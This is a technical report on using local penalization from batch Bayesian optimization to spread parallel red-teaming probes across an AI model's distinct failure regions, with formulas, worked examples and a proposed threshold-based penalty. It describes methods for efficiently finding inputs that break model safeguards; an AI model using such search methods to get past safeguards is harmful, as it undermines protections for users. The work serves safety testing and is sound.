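# Local penalization for spreading parallel red-teaming probes across a model's failures

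## Red-teaming as a search with few queries

Local penalization is a rule for choosing several test points at once while keeping them spread apart. It comes from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the highest value of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or resources. *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2015) proposed the rule for work such as configuring machine-learning algorithms and designing biological experiments, where a team can run several trials in parallel. Red-teaming, the practice of deliberately looking for inputs that make an AI model behave badly, raises much the same problem. Red-teamers, whether people or automated programs, usually work in parallel, and if they all converge on one weakness, they miss the model's other weaknesses.

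### Scores, thresholds and judges

The model under test is the target model, and each test input is a probe. A probe can also be a starting point from which a human tester continues exploring. A judge, either a person or a second AI model, reads the target model's response to a probe x and gives it a failure score f(x), which measures how badly the model behaved. There is no known formula for f, so the only way to learn f(x) is to run the probe and judge the response, which makes red-teaming a search.

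Most uses also need a failure threshold, λ. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on testing generative models, defines a model's failures as the inputs with f(x) ≥ λ. A failure region is a set of nearby inputs that all reach λ. For example, in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an automated testing tool from Anthropic, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly a given bad behavior appears, and the headline results count scores of 7 and above.

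The number is only as reliable as the rules for assigning it. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tell testers to write those rules before testing starts, since two reviewers can otherwise disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same conversation. Their graders first score what the user asked for, from the prompt alone, and then how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Together, the two scores determine one of three severity levels. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. SecurityBrief UK describes another scheme, which adds four ratings and sorts the total into bands. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use only 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. So f often takes only a few values.

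It is also noisy. Gupta and colleagues compared eleven judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts, and the best judge reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the humans. That is good agreement, but the sample was small and they had tuned the judging prompts partly on that same model's mistakes. When they ran each test scenario five times, scores varied little for scenarios with very high or very low averages, but widely for those in the middle. A search with a threshold may therefore count a borderline probe as a failure on one run and a success on the next.

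### Why each probe is expensive

Failures of well-defended models are rare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public competition the company ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, the rate was 0.3%, or about one success in 330 attempts. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all. These rates are averages over people of very uneven skill, so a careful expert would do better, but an expert's hours cost more.

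Those hours have been growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports that getting past the later one's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from minutes to several hours. The increase varies widely across developers. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each, but did not break those of the other two.

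Automatic testing is cheaper per probe but can still be slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues point out that a single response can take seconds to generate, reliable scoring often needs paid raters or an expensive judge model, and a full round of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars.

Roussel, Edelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics*, give a simple formula for the total cost of a search:

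T = N(E + D) + I

Here N is the number of trials, E the resources needed to run one trial, D the resources needed to decide which trial to run next, and I the resources needed for setup. If E is small, a crude method with a large N is good enough. If E is large, it is worth using more resources on D to reduce N. Bayesian optimization suits red-teaming because E is a run of the target model plus a judgment, or an hour of a person's time, whereas D can be a few seconds of computing.

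### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

Bayesian optimization works in a loop. It first fits a surrogate to the scores collected so far. The surrogate is a statistical model that predicts f at untested inputs and takes little compute to run. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to rate how useful it would be to test each input next. The loop tests the input with the highest rating as the next probe and adds its score to the data.

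The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. For every input x, it gives a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Roussel and colleagues compare it to a string pinned at the measured points. There is little doubt about where the string runs close to a pin, but it could be almost anywhere far from all of them.

The kernel states how similar "similar" is. A common choice, the radial basis function kernel, is

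k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where v is the variance of the scores before any testing, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ℓ is the lengthscale. For text, the distance has to come from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt. The lengthscale sets how far one result carries. With a short ℓ, a score is informative only about close neighbors; with a long one, it shifts predictions over a wide area, and the fitted surface loses its fine detail. Testers usually let the data choose ℓ, by taking the value that makes the observed scores most probable. Roussel and colleagues consider the radial basis function kernel too smooth for most real functions and suggest starting from the Matérn kernel, a relative with an extra setting for roughness. Huang and colleagues use a Matérn kernel on prompt embeddings.

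After some probes have come back, let y be the list of their scores, m the average score expected in advance, K the table of kernel values between every pair of tested inputs, c(x) the list of kernel values between x and each tested input, and s² the variance of the noise. Then

μ(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(x)

where I is now the identity matrix. In words, the predicted mean starts at m and moves toward the scores of nearby tested inputs. The variance starts at v and shrinks near anything already tested. The scores y do not appear in the second formula at all: once ℓ, v and s² are fixed, the uncertainty that a probe will remove depends only on where it is, and a tester can work that out before running it.

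### Choosing the next probe

Two acquisition functions come up throughout the literature, and González and colleagues test their rule with both. The upper confidence bound is

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

with κ ≥ 0. A larger κ favors inputs about which little is known; González and colleagues set it to 2 in one of their main comparisons. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new score would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. With u = (μ(x) − best) / σ(x), it equals

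EI(x) = σ(x) · [uΦ(u) + φ(u)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

An invented example shows how they behave. Suppose failure scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, there is no noise, and the only probe tested so far scored 6. Four candidates remain, at different distances from that probe.

| Distance from the tested probe, in lengthscales | μ | σ | μ + 2σ | Expected improvement over 6 |
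|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.65 | 0.94 | 7.53 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4.82 | 1.59 | 8.00 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3.41 | 1.98 | 7.37 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 2.00 | 7.03 | 0.06 |

Expected improvement is highest, by a narrow margin, for the nearest candidate. The upper confidence bound is highest for the candidate at distance 1, where the prediction is still fairly high and the uncertainty is greater.

### Five testers, one probe

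All of this assumes one probe at a time. *Review of Large-Scale Simulation Optimization* (2024) calls Bayesian optimization inherently sequential and attributes the difficulty to choosing the points, since fitting the surrogate to several results at once is not very hard.

Suppose five testers are free at the same time, and each uses the table above to pick the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. All five will pick the candidate at distance 1, because the calculation involves no randomness. Giving each tester a different one of the top five candidates seldom helps. The acquisition function usually varies smoothly, so the runners-up tend to be close to the top candidate, and in a prompt pool (a fixed list of candidate prompts) they may well be rewordings of it.

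A single tester working in sequence would never do this. Suppose the candidate at distance 1 scores exactly as predicted, 4.82. Its uncertainty drops to zero, and its upper confidence bound falls from 8.00 to 4.82. If the four candidates lie in a line, the bounds of its neighbors fall too, because the result is informative about them. The bound at 0.5 drops from 7.53 to 6.35, and the bound at 2 drops from 7.37 to 6.36. The bound at 3 barely changes, and at 6.98 it is now the highest, so the tester probes that candidate next. Updating after each result spreads the probes out, but parallel testers have to choose their probes before any results arrive.

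The duplicates have some value. When the judge is noisy and the target model answers differently each time, five runs of one probe give a steadier estimate of its score, but the team didn't ask for repeats.

González and colleagues treat sequential search as the ideal for any batch, meaning a group of probes chosen before any of their results are known. In theory, a batch method could imitate it by averaging the acquisition function over every score that the pending probes might return, but they call that calculation intractable even for small batches. *Global optimization of complex optical structures using Baysian optimization* (2017) reports the same problem on a computer cluster running up to twelve simulations at once. Each new simulation has to avoid settings still being tested, and averaging over the possible outcomes takes too much computation. According to *Sampling Acquisition Functions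 for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2019), the prevalent approach is to alter the acquisition function after each choice so that the same neighborhood is not chosen again. Local penalization multiplies the acquisition function by a factor between 0 and 1 that is lowest close to each probe already chosen.

### The worst input, or many failures

A red team may be looking for the single worst input, the x that maximizes f. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the red-teamer has a fixed amount of compute and wants to find the one query most likely to draw out a given behavior. The red-teamer must choose between generating many queries with a model that uses less compute per query and generating fewer with a better model, for example 50,000 or 5,000.

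The other goal is to find many different failures, which means reaching as many separate parts of the set f(x) ≥ λ as the budget allows. A developer repairing a model generally needs this, since fixing one failure may not fix an unrelated one.

The two goals come apart quickly. On a scale from 1 to 10 with the threshold at 7, a probe that scores 10 ends the search for the worst input, because nothing can score higher. The search for different failures has only just begun. Expected improvement is a poor guide from that point on: an untested region full of 8s would be a real discovery, yet it offers no improvement on 10. (A Gaussian process has no upper limit on its predictions, so the formula would still return small positive values, but they would be credit for scores that cannot occur.)

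A count of failures can also mislead, since a hundred failures may be one failure in a hundred wordings. Huang and colleagues report both the number and the variety. With a budget of 100 queries and a fixed pool of reasoning questions, 48% of the questions picked by one version of their Gaussian process method made the target model fail, against 17.3% of questions picked at random. On their diversity measure, which combines spread over topics with spread in embedding space, the method's picks scored 0.54 and the random ones 0.59. They interpret a value near 0.5 as a sign of minor variations on one failure pattern. The pool itself probably explains some of the similarity, since the random picks scored only slightly higher, and these failures were wrong answers rather than unsafe ones. Still, the method found almost three times as many failures as random selection without finding a wider range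 of them.

González and colleagues published local penalization as a way to find the global maximum of f, which in red-teaming means finding the worst input. No published study appears to have tested directly on a language model whether the rule also suits a search for many different failures. It may not, because a neighborhood that cannot contain the worst failure can still contain plenty of others, and steering testers away from it may leave those failures undiscovered.

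## How local penalization chooses a batch

### The ideal rule

Under the ideal batch rule of González and colleagues, which averages over the scores that pending probes might return, the third probe of a batch is

x₃ = arg max ∫∫ α(x | y₁, y₂) · p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) dy₁ dy₂

Here α(x | y₁, y₂) is the acquisition function given y₁ and y₂, the scores of the first two probes, x₁ and x₂. Arg max means the input x at which the expression is highest, and p is the probability the Gaussian process gives to each possible score.

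This formula is hard to compute because, in a sequential search, the second probe x₂ depends on the first score y₁. The tester might stay nearby after a high score but would move elsewhere after a low one. Each possible y₁ therefore needs its own search for the best x₂, and each x₂ has its own range of scores. Even if the judge used only ten different scores, the fifth probe of a batch would depend on 10,000 (10⁴) possible histories, each with its own updated Gaussian process and search for the maximum. *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation* (Alvi, Ru and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler version that holds the earlier probes fixed and averages only over their scores. That removes the nested searches but still requires averaging over one unknown score for every pending probe.

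### Maximize, penalize, repeat

Local penalization replaces the averaging with a guess about its result. González and colleagues argue that with the kernels people use in practice, a new result mostly changes the acquisition function by making a dip around the probe. So they put the dip in by hand:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far and compute the acquisition function α(x).
2. Choose the input with the highest α as the first probe, x₁.
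3. Multiply α by a local penalizer φ(x; x₁), which is low near x₁ and rises toward 1 farther away.
4. Choose the input with the highest product as x₂, multiply by φ(x; x₂) as well, and continue until the batch is full.
5. Run all the probes in parallel, add their scores to the data, drop the penalizers and return to step 1.

The k-th probe is therefore

xₖ = arg max g(α(x)) · φ(x; x₁) · φ(x; x₂) · … · φ(x; xₖ₋₁)

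Here φ is the penalizer, not the normal density in the formula for expected improvement. The function g keeps the acquisition function positive. Without it, wherever an upper confidence bound is negative, multiplying by a penalty such as 0.2 would raise the score of inputs close to a chosen probe instead of lowering it. González and colleagues use g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) in that case and leave expected improvement unchanged because it is already positive. Secondmind Labs' software library, documented in *trieste.acquisition.function.greedy_batch*, includes the method and accepts only strictly positive acquisition functions. It works with logarithms, adding penalties where the formula multiplies them, because this is numerically more stable.

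Because the method multiplies the upper confidence bound by the penalties, the batch it chooses can depend on where the failure scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every score would leave the penalizers unchanged, since they depend only on differences between scores, but it would make the upper confidence bounds nearly equal in relative terms. The penalties would then almost entirely determine which probes are chosen, so a team using this acquisition function should consider where to set the zero.

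Penalizers only keep probes away from other probes in the same batch. Probes from earlier batches affect the choice through the Gaussian process, whose σ is small around them. According to *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026), that may not be enough when the acquisition function is almost flat, so the paper adds a separate penalty around points from previous batches.

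The Gaussian process stays the same from step 1 to step 5. González and colleagues present this mainly as a gain in speed, since a full update after every choice takes computing time that grows with the cube of the number of scores. The gain is minor for red-teaming. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *Efficient Conditioning*, describe a shortcut whose computing time grows only with the square, and they measured about 0.4 milliseconds per update with 50 scores. A single response from the target model can take thousands of times as long, and an expert's probe longer still. Local penalization is therefore worth using here only if it puts the probes in good places.

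### The exclusion radius

How wide should the dip be? González and colleagues start from the assumption that f cannot change too fast. It has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Let M be the highest failure score that any input reaches, and let x* be an input that reaches it. Applying the inequality to x* and a chosen probe xⱼ gives

M − f(xⱼ) ≤ L · ‖x* − xⱼ‖

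and dividing by L gives

‖x* − xⱼ‖ ≥ (M − f(xⱼ)) / L = rⱼ

The right-hand side is the exclusion radius, rⱼ. The worst input cannot be closer to the probe than this, because the score would then have to rise by more than L per unit of distance. For example, if L is 2 and a probe scores 0.6 below the maximum, the worst input is at least 0.3 away.

The probe is still pending, though, so f(xⱼ) is unknown. The Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution for it with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The radius then has a normal distribution too, with mean (M − μⱼ)/L and standard deviation σⱼ/L. The penalizer is the probability that an input at distance d from the probe lies outside the radius:

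φ = P(rⱼ ≤ d) = Φ((L·d − M + μⱼ) / σⱼ)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At the expected radius φ is exactly one half. It rises from 0.16 to 0.84 between one standard deviation inside that distance and one standard deviation outside it, so an uncertain prediction gives the dip a gradual edge and a confident one gives it a sharp edge.

In an invented example with M = 0.9 and L = 2, the surrogate predicts a mean score of 0.8 for probe A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.3 for probe W, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected radius is (0.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.05 for A and (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.30 for W.

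| Distance from the probe | φ around A | φ around W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

A second tester working 0.10 from A loses only 16% of the acquisition value, but one working 0.10 from W loses 98%. The rule lets testers crowd around a probe that already looks bad and keeps them well away from one that looks harmless. That makes sense for a team that wants the single worst input, since the area around a harmless-looking probe cannot contain it. Other goals need a different radius. For example, Qing, Knudde and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to find the whole region where a function meets a requirement.

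The formula treats M and L as exact, although both are estimates. Multiplying the penalizers also treats the radii of different probes as independent, although a Gaussian process models the scores of neighboring probes as correlated.

### Estimating M and L

González and colleagues suggest setting M to the highest predicted mean over all inputs or, as a rougher estimate, to the best score so far. Folch, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization*, prefer the best score because it takes less computation and they expect the two values to be very similar. The values may differ more when the judge is noisy, because the best recorded score can be high by chance, and the predicted mean would partly average out that noise.

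More often, the best score so far is too low because nobody has found the maximum yet. Alvi and colleagues point out that this makes the exclusion radii too small. For probe A, if the best score so far is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the expected radius is zero and φ at A rises from 0.16 to 0.50. If the best score is 0.7, the expected radius is negative and φ at A is 0.84, so the penalty almost disappears around the most promising probe in the batch.

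Emukit, another library, lets the user set both the optimum, M, and the Lipschitz constant by hand. If a team sets M to 10 because the scale ends there, but the target model never scores above 8, every radius will be too large, and the penalized region around one of the probes may cover the worst input.

L is harder. It isn't even unique: if 2 is a valid limit on how fast scores change, so is 3. González and colleagues want the smallest valid value, because a smaller L gives larger exclusion zones and a more efficient search. That value is the steepest slope of f anywhere. Since f is unknown, they use the steepest slope of the predicted mean instead:

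L̂ = max ‖∇μ(x)‖

The slope of μ at any input can be computed from the same kernel and scores as μ, so no extra probes are needed. The kernel must have second derivatives.

They tested the slope estimate on a wavy function of two variables whose steepest slope is about 8.81. They sampled up to 50 random points at three noise levels, including zero, and repeated the test 30 times. The average estimate approached the true value as the number of points grew, but more slowly when there was more noise. This is encouraging for a smooth function with two inputs. The estimate is unlikely to be as accurate for text, which has far more dimensions, and where a small edit to a prompt can flip the response.

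The estimate also leaves out uncertainty about the slope, as González and colleagues acknowledge. Early in a search, a mean predicted from a handful of scores is usually flatter than f, which makes L̂ too small. The library from Secondmind Labs can lower L̂ further because it looks for the steepest slope in a random sample of inputs, 500 by default, and the sample can miss the steepest place. The library estimates L̂ once per batch and reuses it for every probe.

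When L̂ is too small, the radii are too large. If the true L in the example is 2 but the estimate is 1, the expected radius around W doubles to 0.60, and the rule steers testers away from an area that could contain the worst input. *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent* warns that overly large radii in its own penalty make the batch depend on distance and hardly on the acquisition function. When L̂ is too large, the radii are too small and the probes bunch together again. González and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is learning an L that is valid but also small enough.

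*Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* defends using the method even when f has no Lipschitz constant, on the grounds that it only models how new results change the acquisition function. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound are smooth functions of μ and σ, so with a suitable kernel they have a Lipschitz constant even when f does not. This is a fair defense of putting some dip around each probe, but it doesn't justify the dip's particular width, which comes from an inequality about f.

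### A batch, step by step

Local penalization can form a batch from the four candidates in the earlier example, which lie in a line at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 lengthscales from a probe that scored 6. M is the best score, 6. The predicted mean falls from 6 toward the average of 3 with distance from the probe. It falls fastest one lengthscale away, at 1.82 points per lengthscale, so L = 1.82.

The candidate at 1 has the highest upper confidence bound, so it becomes the first probe. Its predicted score is 4.82, which gives an expected radius of (6 − 4.82)/1.82 = 0.65 lengthscales. The upper confidence bounds are all well above zero, so g can be the identity.

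| Candidate | Upper confidence bound | After penalizing around 1 | After penalizing around 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.53 | 3.26 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 4.84 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 7.03 | 6.60 | 0.46 |

The second probe is the candidate at 3 and the third is the one at 0.5. In this example, a sequential tester whose scores all came back exactly as predicted would pick the same three probes in the same order.

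Local penalization fails in this example when the acquisition function is expected improvement. The first probe is the candidate at 0.5, which has a predicted score of 5.65 and an expected radius of only 0.19 lengthscales. The penalizer reduces expected improvement at the next candidate, at 1, from 0.21 to 0.15. That is still the highest value, so the second tester goes right next to the first. In a sequential search, a score of 5.65 at the first probe would reduce expected improvement at 1 to 0.005, and the tester would move to the far end of the line.

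The difference arises because the exclusion radius depends on how far a probe's predicted score falls short of M, while the distance over which a result removes uncertainty depends on the lengthscale. Nagaswetha and Pathak calculate that, with little noise and no earlier probes nearby, a result removes at least half the variance at every input within about 0.83 lengthscales. A probe with a predicted score close to M therefore has a tiny exclusion radius, even though its result will be informative about a much wider area. They also show that updating a Gaussian process with an invented score lowers the acquisition function around the probe much as a penalizer does, but the kernel sets the width and L isn't needed.

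### A penalizer that reaches zero

Alvi and colleagues also found that the original penalizer never reaches zero, even at the chosen probe. Its minimum around A is 0.16, so if the acquisition function at A is more than about six times as high as anywhere else, A is chosen again and two testers get the same probe. When a chosen probe's predicted score equals the estimate of M, an acquisition value twice as high as anywhere else is enough for this to happen.

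Their hard penalizer is a straight ramp that starts at zero:

φ = min{ d / (|M − μⱼ|/L + γσⱼ/L), 1 }

The denominator is the expected radius plus a margin for uncertainty, and γ sets the size of the margin. They justify the margin by stating that the true radius has around a 99% probability of staying below the expected radius plus 1.5σⱼ/L. Under the normal distribution that the Gaussian process predicts, that probability is only 93%, and it drops to 84% with γ = 1, the value they use in their experiments.

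With γ = 1, the ramp around A reaches 1 at a distance of 0.10. It is still 0.50 at a distance of 0.05, as before, but it is now 0 at A, so A cannot be assigned twice. The margin also helps when the estimate of M is too low. If M is estimated at 0.8, the expected radius around A shrinks to 0, but the margin of 0.05 remains.

The name "hard" is slightly misleading, however. Around W, the ramp reaches 1 only at a distance of 0.40, and before that it penalizes less than the original. At a distance of 0.10 it is 0.25, against 0.02 for the original penalizer, and at 0.20 it is 0.50, against 0.16. So the change mainly prevents duplicates of high-scoring probes, and a second tester can work near a low-scoring one more easily than before.

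The ramp has a sharp corner where it reaches 1, which is awkward for gradient-based optimizers. Alvi and colleagues replace the corner with a smooth approximation, which leaves a small penalty at the edge (0.87 instead of 1 with their settings). A team that picks from a prompt pool doesn't need the approximation, because it can compute the exact value for every prompt.

### A separate Lipschitz constant for each probe

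A single L for the whole input space has to be large enough for the place where f is steepest. Where f changes much more slowly, the exclusion radii are too small. Alvi and colleagues describe a pending probe in an unexplored region. A large L makes the probe's exclusion radius small, so the rule places several more probes in the same region before the first result is back.

Their illustration has a single input, six scores and two pending probes, at −1 and 1. The predicted mean is steep in the middle, so the global estimate of L is 3.47 and both pending probes get narrow exclusion zones. The next probe then lands in the flat area near −1. When they estimate L separately around each probe, it is only 0.712 at −1, so the exclusion zone there has a radius almost five times as large, and the next probe goes to the peak in the middle.

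González and colleagues had already suggested using the slope of the predicted mean at the probe itself. But the slope is zero at a local peak of the predicted mean, so a probe there gets an infinite radius unless its predicted score equals M exactly. Alvi and colleagues avoided most such cases by taking the steepest slope within a box around the probe, with sides one lengthscale long. They fitted a separate lengthscale to each input dimension, so the box can be longer in some directions than in others.

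Using a separate L for each probe weakens the argument behind the exclusion radius. The inequality rules out the maximum only if L limits the slope all the way from the probe to the maximum, and a slope measured inside a small box may not limit the slope outside it. If the local estimate around W is 0.5 instead of 2, the expected radius grows from 0.30 to 1.20, which may extend far outside the box.

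The predicted mean can also be flat because nobody has tested anything nearby. Far from every tested input, it returns to the average score. The local estimate of L is then close to zero, so one pending probe can keep the rest of the batch out of a very large area. Alvi and colleagues intend this because it sends the other testers to different places, which is reasonable for a team that expects one result to settle whether an area is interesting. But in a red-teaming exercise the untested area might be an entire topic, such as medical advice or a language that nobody on the team has tried, and the rule would give it only one tester for the whole batch.

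### When the peaks run out

Each penalizer removes one high region of the acquisition function, and there may be few of them. Alvi and colleagues warn that the rule soon runs out of valuable places to choose unless the function has many well-separated peaks. If there are four separate peaks and the batch has 20 probes, the first four probes can take the peaks, but the other 16 have to go to the slopes between them or to areas where the surrogate predicts low values.

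They offered this to explain why, to their surprise, their penalty methods needed fewer probes when each free tester received a new probe immediately than when everyone waited for the batch to finish. The advantage grew with the number of testers. In a complete batch, the penalties are centered exactly on the peaks of the current acquisition function. When testers finish at different times, the surrogate has been updated with new results since the pending probes were placed, so the peaks have often moved elsewhere and the penalties don't suppress them. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the formula.

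With the four candidates, the highest penalized value falls from 8.00 for the first probe to 6.60 for the second and 2.56 for the third. In the sequential search, where the Gaussian process is up to date at each step, the upper confidence bounds are 8.00, 6.98 and 6.33. The third probe is still a good one, but the penalties make it look much worse than it is. This does no harm with only four candidates, but in a large prompt pool, a prompt with a low bound could be chosen instead simply because it is far from everything else.

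González and colleagues recommend their method especially for acquisition functions with several peaks, which they say are common in the first rounds of a search. Large batches are therefore safest at the beginning. Later, when the surrogate points to only one or two areas, a team of 20 would do better to choose a few probes at a time than all 20 at once.

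## Changing the penalty to find several failure regions

Late in a search, the one or two areas that still look promising are often where the team has already found failures. If the goal is to find many different failures, sending more testers there wastes most of the batch, and the exclusion radius makes this clustering more likely.

### Where the original radius goes wrong

The exclusion radius shrinks toward zero as a probe's predicted score approaches M. González and colleagues intended this for finding a maximum. The worst failure a team knows about therefore gets the smallest exclusion zone, so testers keep probing near it.

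The radius is too wide around probes that look harmless. In the earlier example, with M = 0.9 and L = 2, probe W had a predicted score of 0.3 and an expected radius of 0.30. No input closer than that can score 0.9. But if the failure threshold λ is 0.5, an input only 0.10 away could reach it, because scores can rise by 0.2 over that distance. The rule therefore discourages testers from trying inputs between 0.10 and 0.30 from W, where there may be failures.

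Crowding is harder to justify when scores are capped. Suppose the maximum score is 1 and a whole region of prompts scores 1. A probe with a predicted score of 1 then has an expected radius of zero, and if the prediction's standard deviation is 0.1, the penalizer is already 0.84 at a distance of 0.05. The method let probes crowd together because a worse failure might be close by, but here no failure can score above 1. When a judge gives only 0s and 1s, this applies to every failure.

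### A penalty based on the threshold

*Batch Selection for Parallelisation of Bayesian Quadrature* (2018) also changes the penalty for another goal, as Qing and colleagues do. It adapts local penalization to Bayesian quadrature, which estimates a function's integral, and limits how fast the acquisition function itself can rise with distance from a chosen probe.

Dai, Bruss and Glotzer (2018), in *Efficient Phase Diagram Sampling by Active Learning*, adapted the penalty to search for the boundary where a material changes phase, for example from liquid to gas. Each simulation returns 1 or −1, and the estimated boundary is where the Gaussian process's mean crosses zero. Running a simulation on that boundary moves the prediction there from 0 to 1 or −1, so any new boundary must be at least 1/L away, where L is the steepest slope of the predicted mean. They derived a second radius from the slope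 of σ, for probes chosen because little is known about them, and used the geometric mean of the two radii in their experiments. With two input variables and batches of five, they located the boundary much more accurately than a regular grid of about the same number of simulations. They did not run the same batches without the penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalty contributed.

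Failure scores are often graded, and a version of the penalty for red-teaming should use the grades. The formula below is this report's own derivation from the Lipschitz inequality, not one from those papers, and no experiments support it yet.

Suppose a probe xⱼ returns the score f(xⱼ), and another input x lies at distance d. The score at x must be between f(xⱼ) − Ld and f(xⱼ) + Ld. If that whole range is at or above λ, x fails. If the whole range is below λ, x passes. Either way, nobody has to test x to know which side of the threshold it is on. Apart from exact ties, the result settles the matter when

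|f(xⱼ) − λ| ≥ L · d

The radius is therefore |f(xⱼ) − λ|/L. While the probe is pending, the penalizer is the probability, under the surrogate's prediction, that the result will leave x unsettled, which happens when f(xⱼ) lands within Ld of the threshold:

φ = Φ((λ + Ld − μⱼ) / σⱼ) − Φ((λ − Ld − μⱼ) / σⱼ)

At the probe itself, d = 0, so the two terms cancel and φ = 0. Two testers therefore cannot get the same probe. Farther away, φ rises toward 1. With scores of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0, the radius is 1/L for either score, which matches the boundary radius Dai and colleagues use.

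With λ = 0.5, the two penalizers compare as follows around probe A (predicted score 0.8, standard deviation 0.1) and probe W (predicted score 0.3, standard deviation 0.2).

| Distance from the probe | A, original | A, threshold | W, original | W, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
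| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The penalty now removes 84% of the acquisition value at a distance of 0.10 from A, up from 16%. At the same distance from W, it removes 52%, down from 98%. A is far above the threshold, so its neighbors almost certainly fail too and there is little point in testing them. W is closer to the threshold and its score is less certain, so we can probably infer less about nearby points from its result.

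When scores take only a few values, λ needs to be chosen carefully. If a judge gives only 0s and 1s, any λ above 0 and up to 1 defines the same failures, but with λ = 1, a probe that scores 1 has a radius of zero, and probes crowd together again. With λ = 0.5, failures and passes both get a radius of 0.5/L. Similarly, on a whole-number scale where failures start at 7, λ = 6.5 works better in the formula than λ = 7.

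A probe with a predicted score right at the threshold also gets a narrow zone. If μⱼ = 0.5 and σⱼ = 0.1, φ is already 0.95 at a distance of 0.10. This follows from the derivation, because we can infer almost nothing about a probe's neighbors from a borderline score. But it means testers can bunch along the edge of a failure region. If this happens, a team could add a minimum distance between probes.

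### The second probe in a batch

Suppose a team uses the predicted probability of failure, Φ((μ − λ)/σ), as its acquisition function. This is always positive, so it needs no transformation before being multiplied by the penalty. Probe A has a probability of 0.999 and goes first. Of the two remaining candidates, B is 0.12 from A and has a probability of 0.90, while C is 0.60 from A and has a probability of 0.60.

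| Candidate | Acquisition value | After the original penalty | After the threshold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The original rule sends the second tester to B, and the threshold rule sends them to C. If A scores 0.8 as predicted, every input within 0.15 of it reaches the threshold. That includes B and every input on the straight line between A and B, so the two belong to the same failure region. Testing B would confirm a failure that the team could already infer. C has a 40% chance of passing, but unlike B, it could reveal a new region.

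Some teams just want a long list of failing prompts, near-duplicates included, perhaps as training data. They should penalize inputs only where a pending result might prove them safe. Half of the formula is enough for that:

φ = 1 − Φ((λ − Ld − μⱼ) / σⱼ)

B then keeps its full value of 0.90 and is the right choice. The SafeOpt algorithm, which tries settings while keeping a measured quantity above a safety limit, uses the same kind of one-sided test. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) explains that SafeOpt adds a setting to its safe set when the estimate at a setting already in the set, minus L times the distance between the two settings, still reaches the limit.

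### Returning to old failures in the next round

In the original procedure, penalties last for only one batch, and this remains true if a team simply swaps in the threshold penalizer. Suppose A does score 0.8, and the prediction errors at A and B have a correlation of 0.9. The predicted score at B stays the same, but its standard deviation falls by more than half, which raises B's probability of failure from 0.90 to 0.998. The next round may therefore return to the failure region that A just revealed.

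The upper confidence bound is less prone to this, because it falls at B as the uncertainty there shrinks. But it also rises with the predicted score, so a known region full of 0.9 scores can still outrank an unexplored one.

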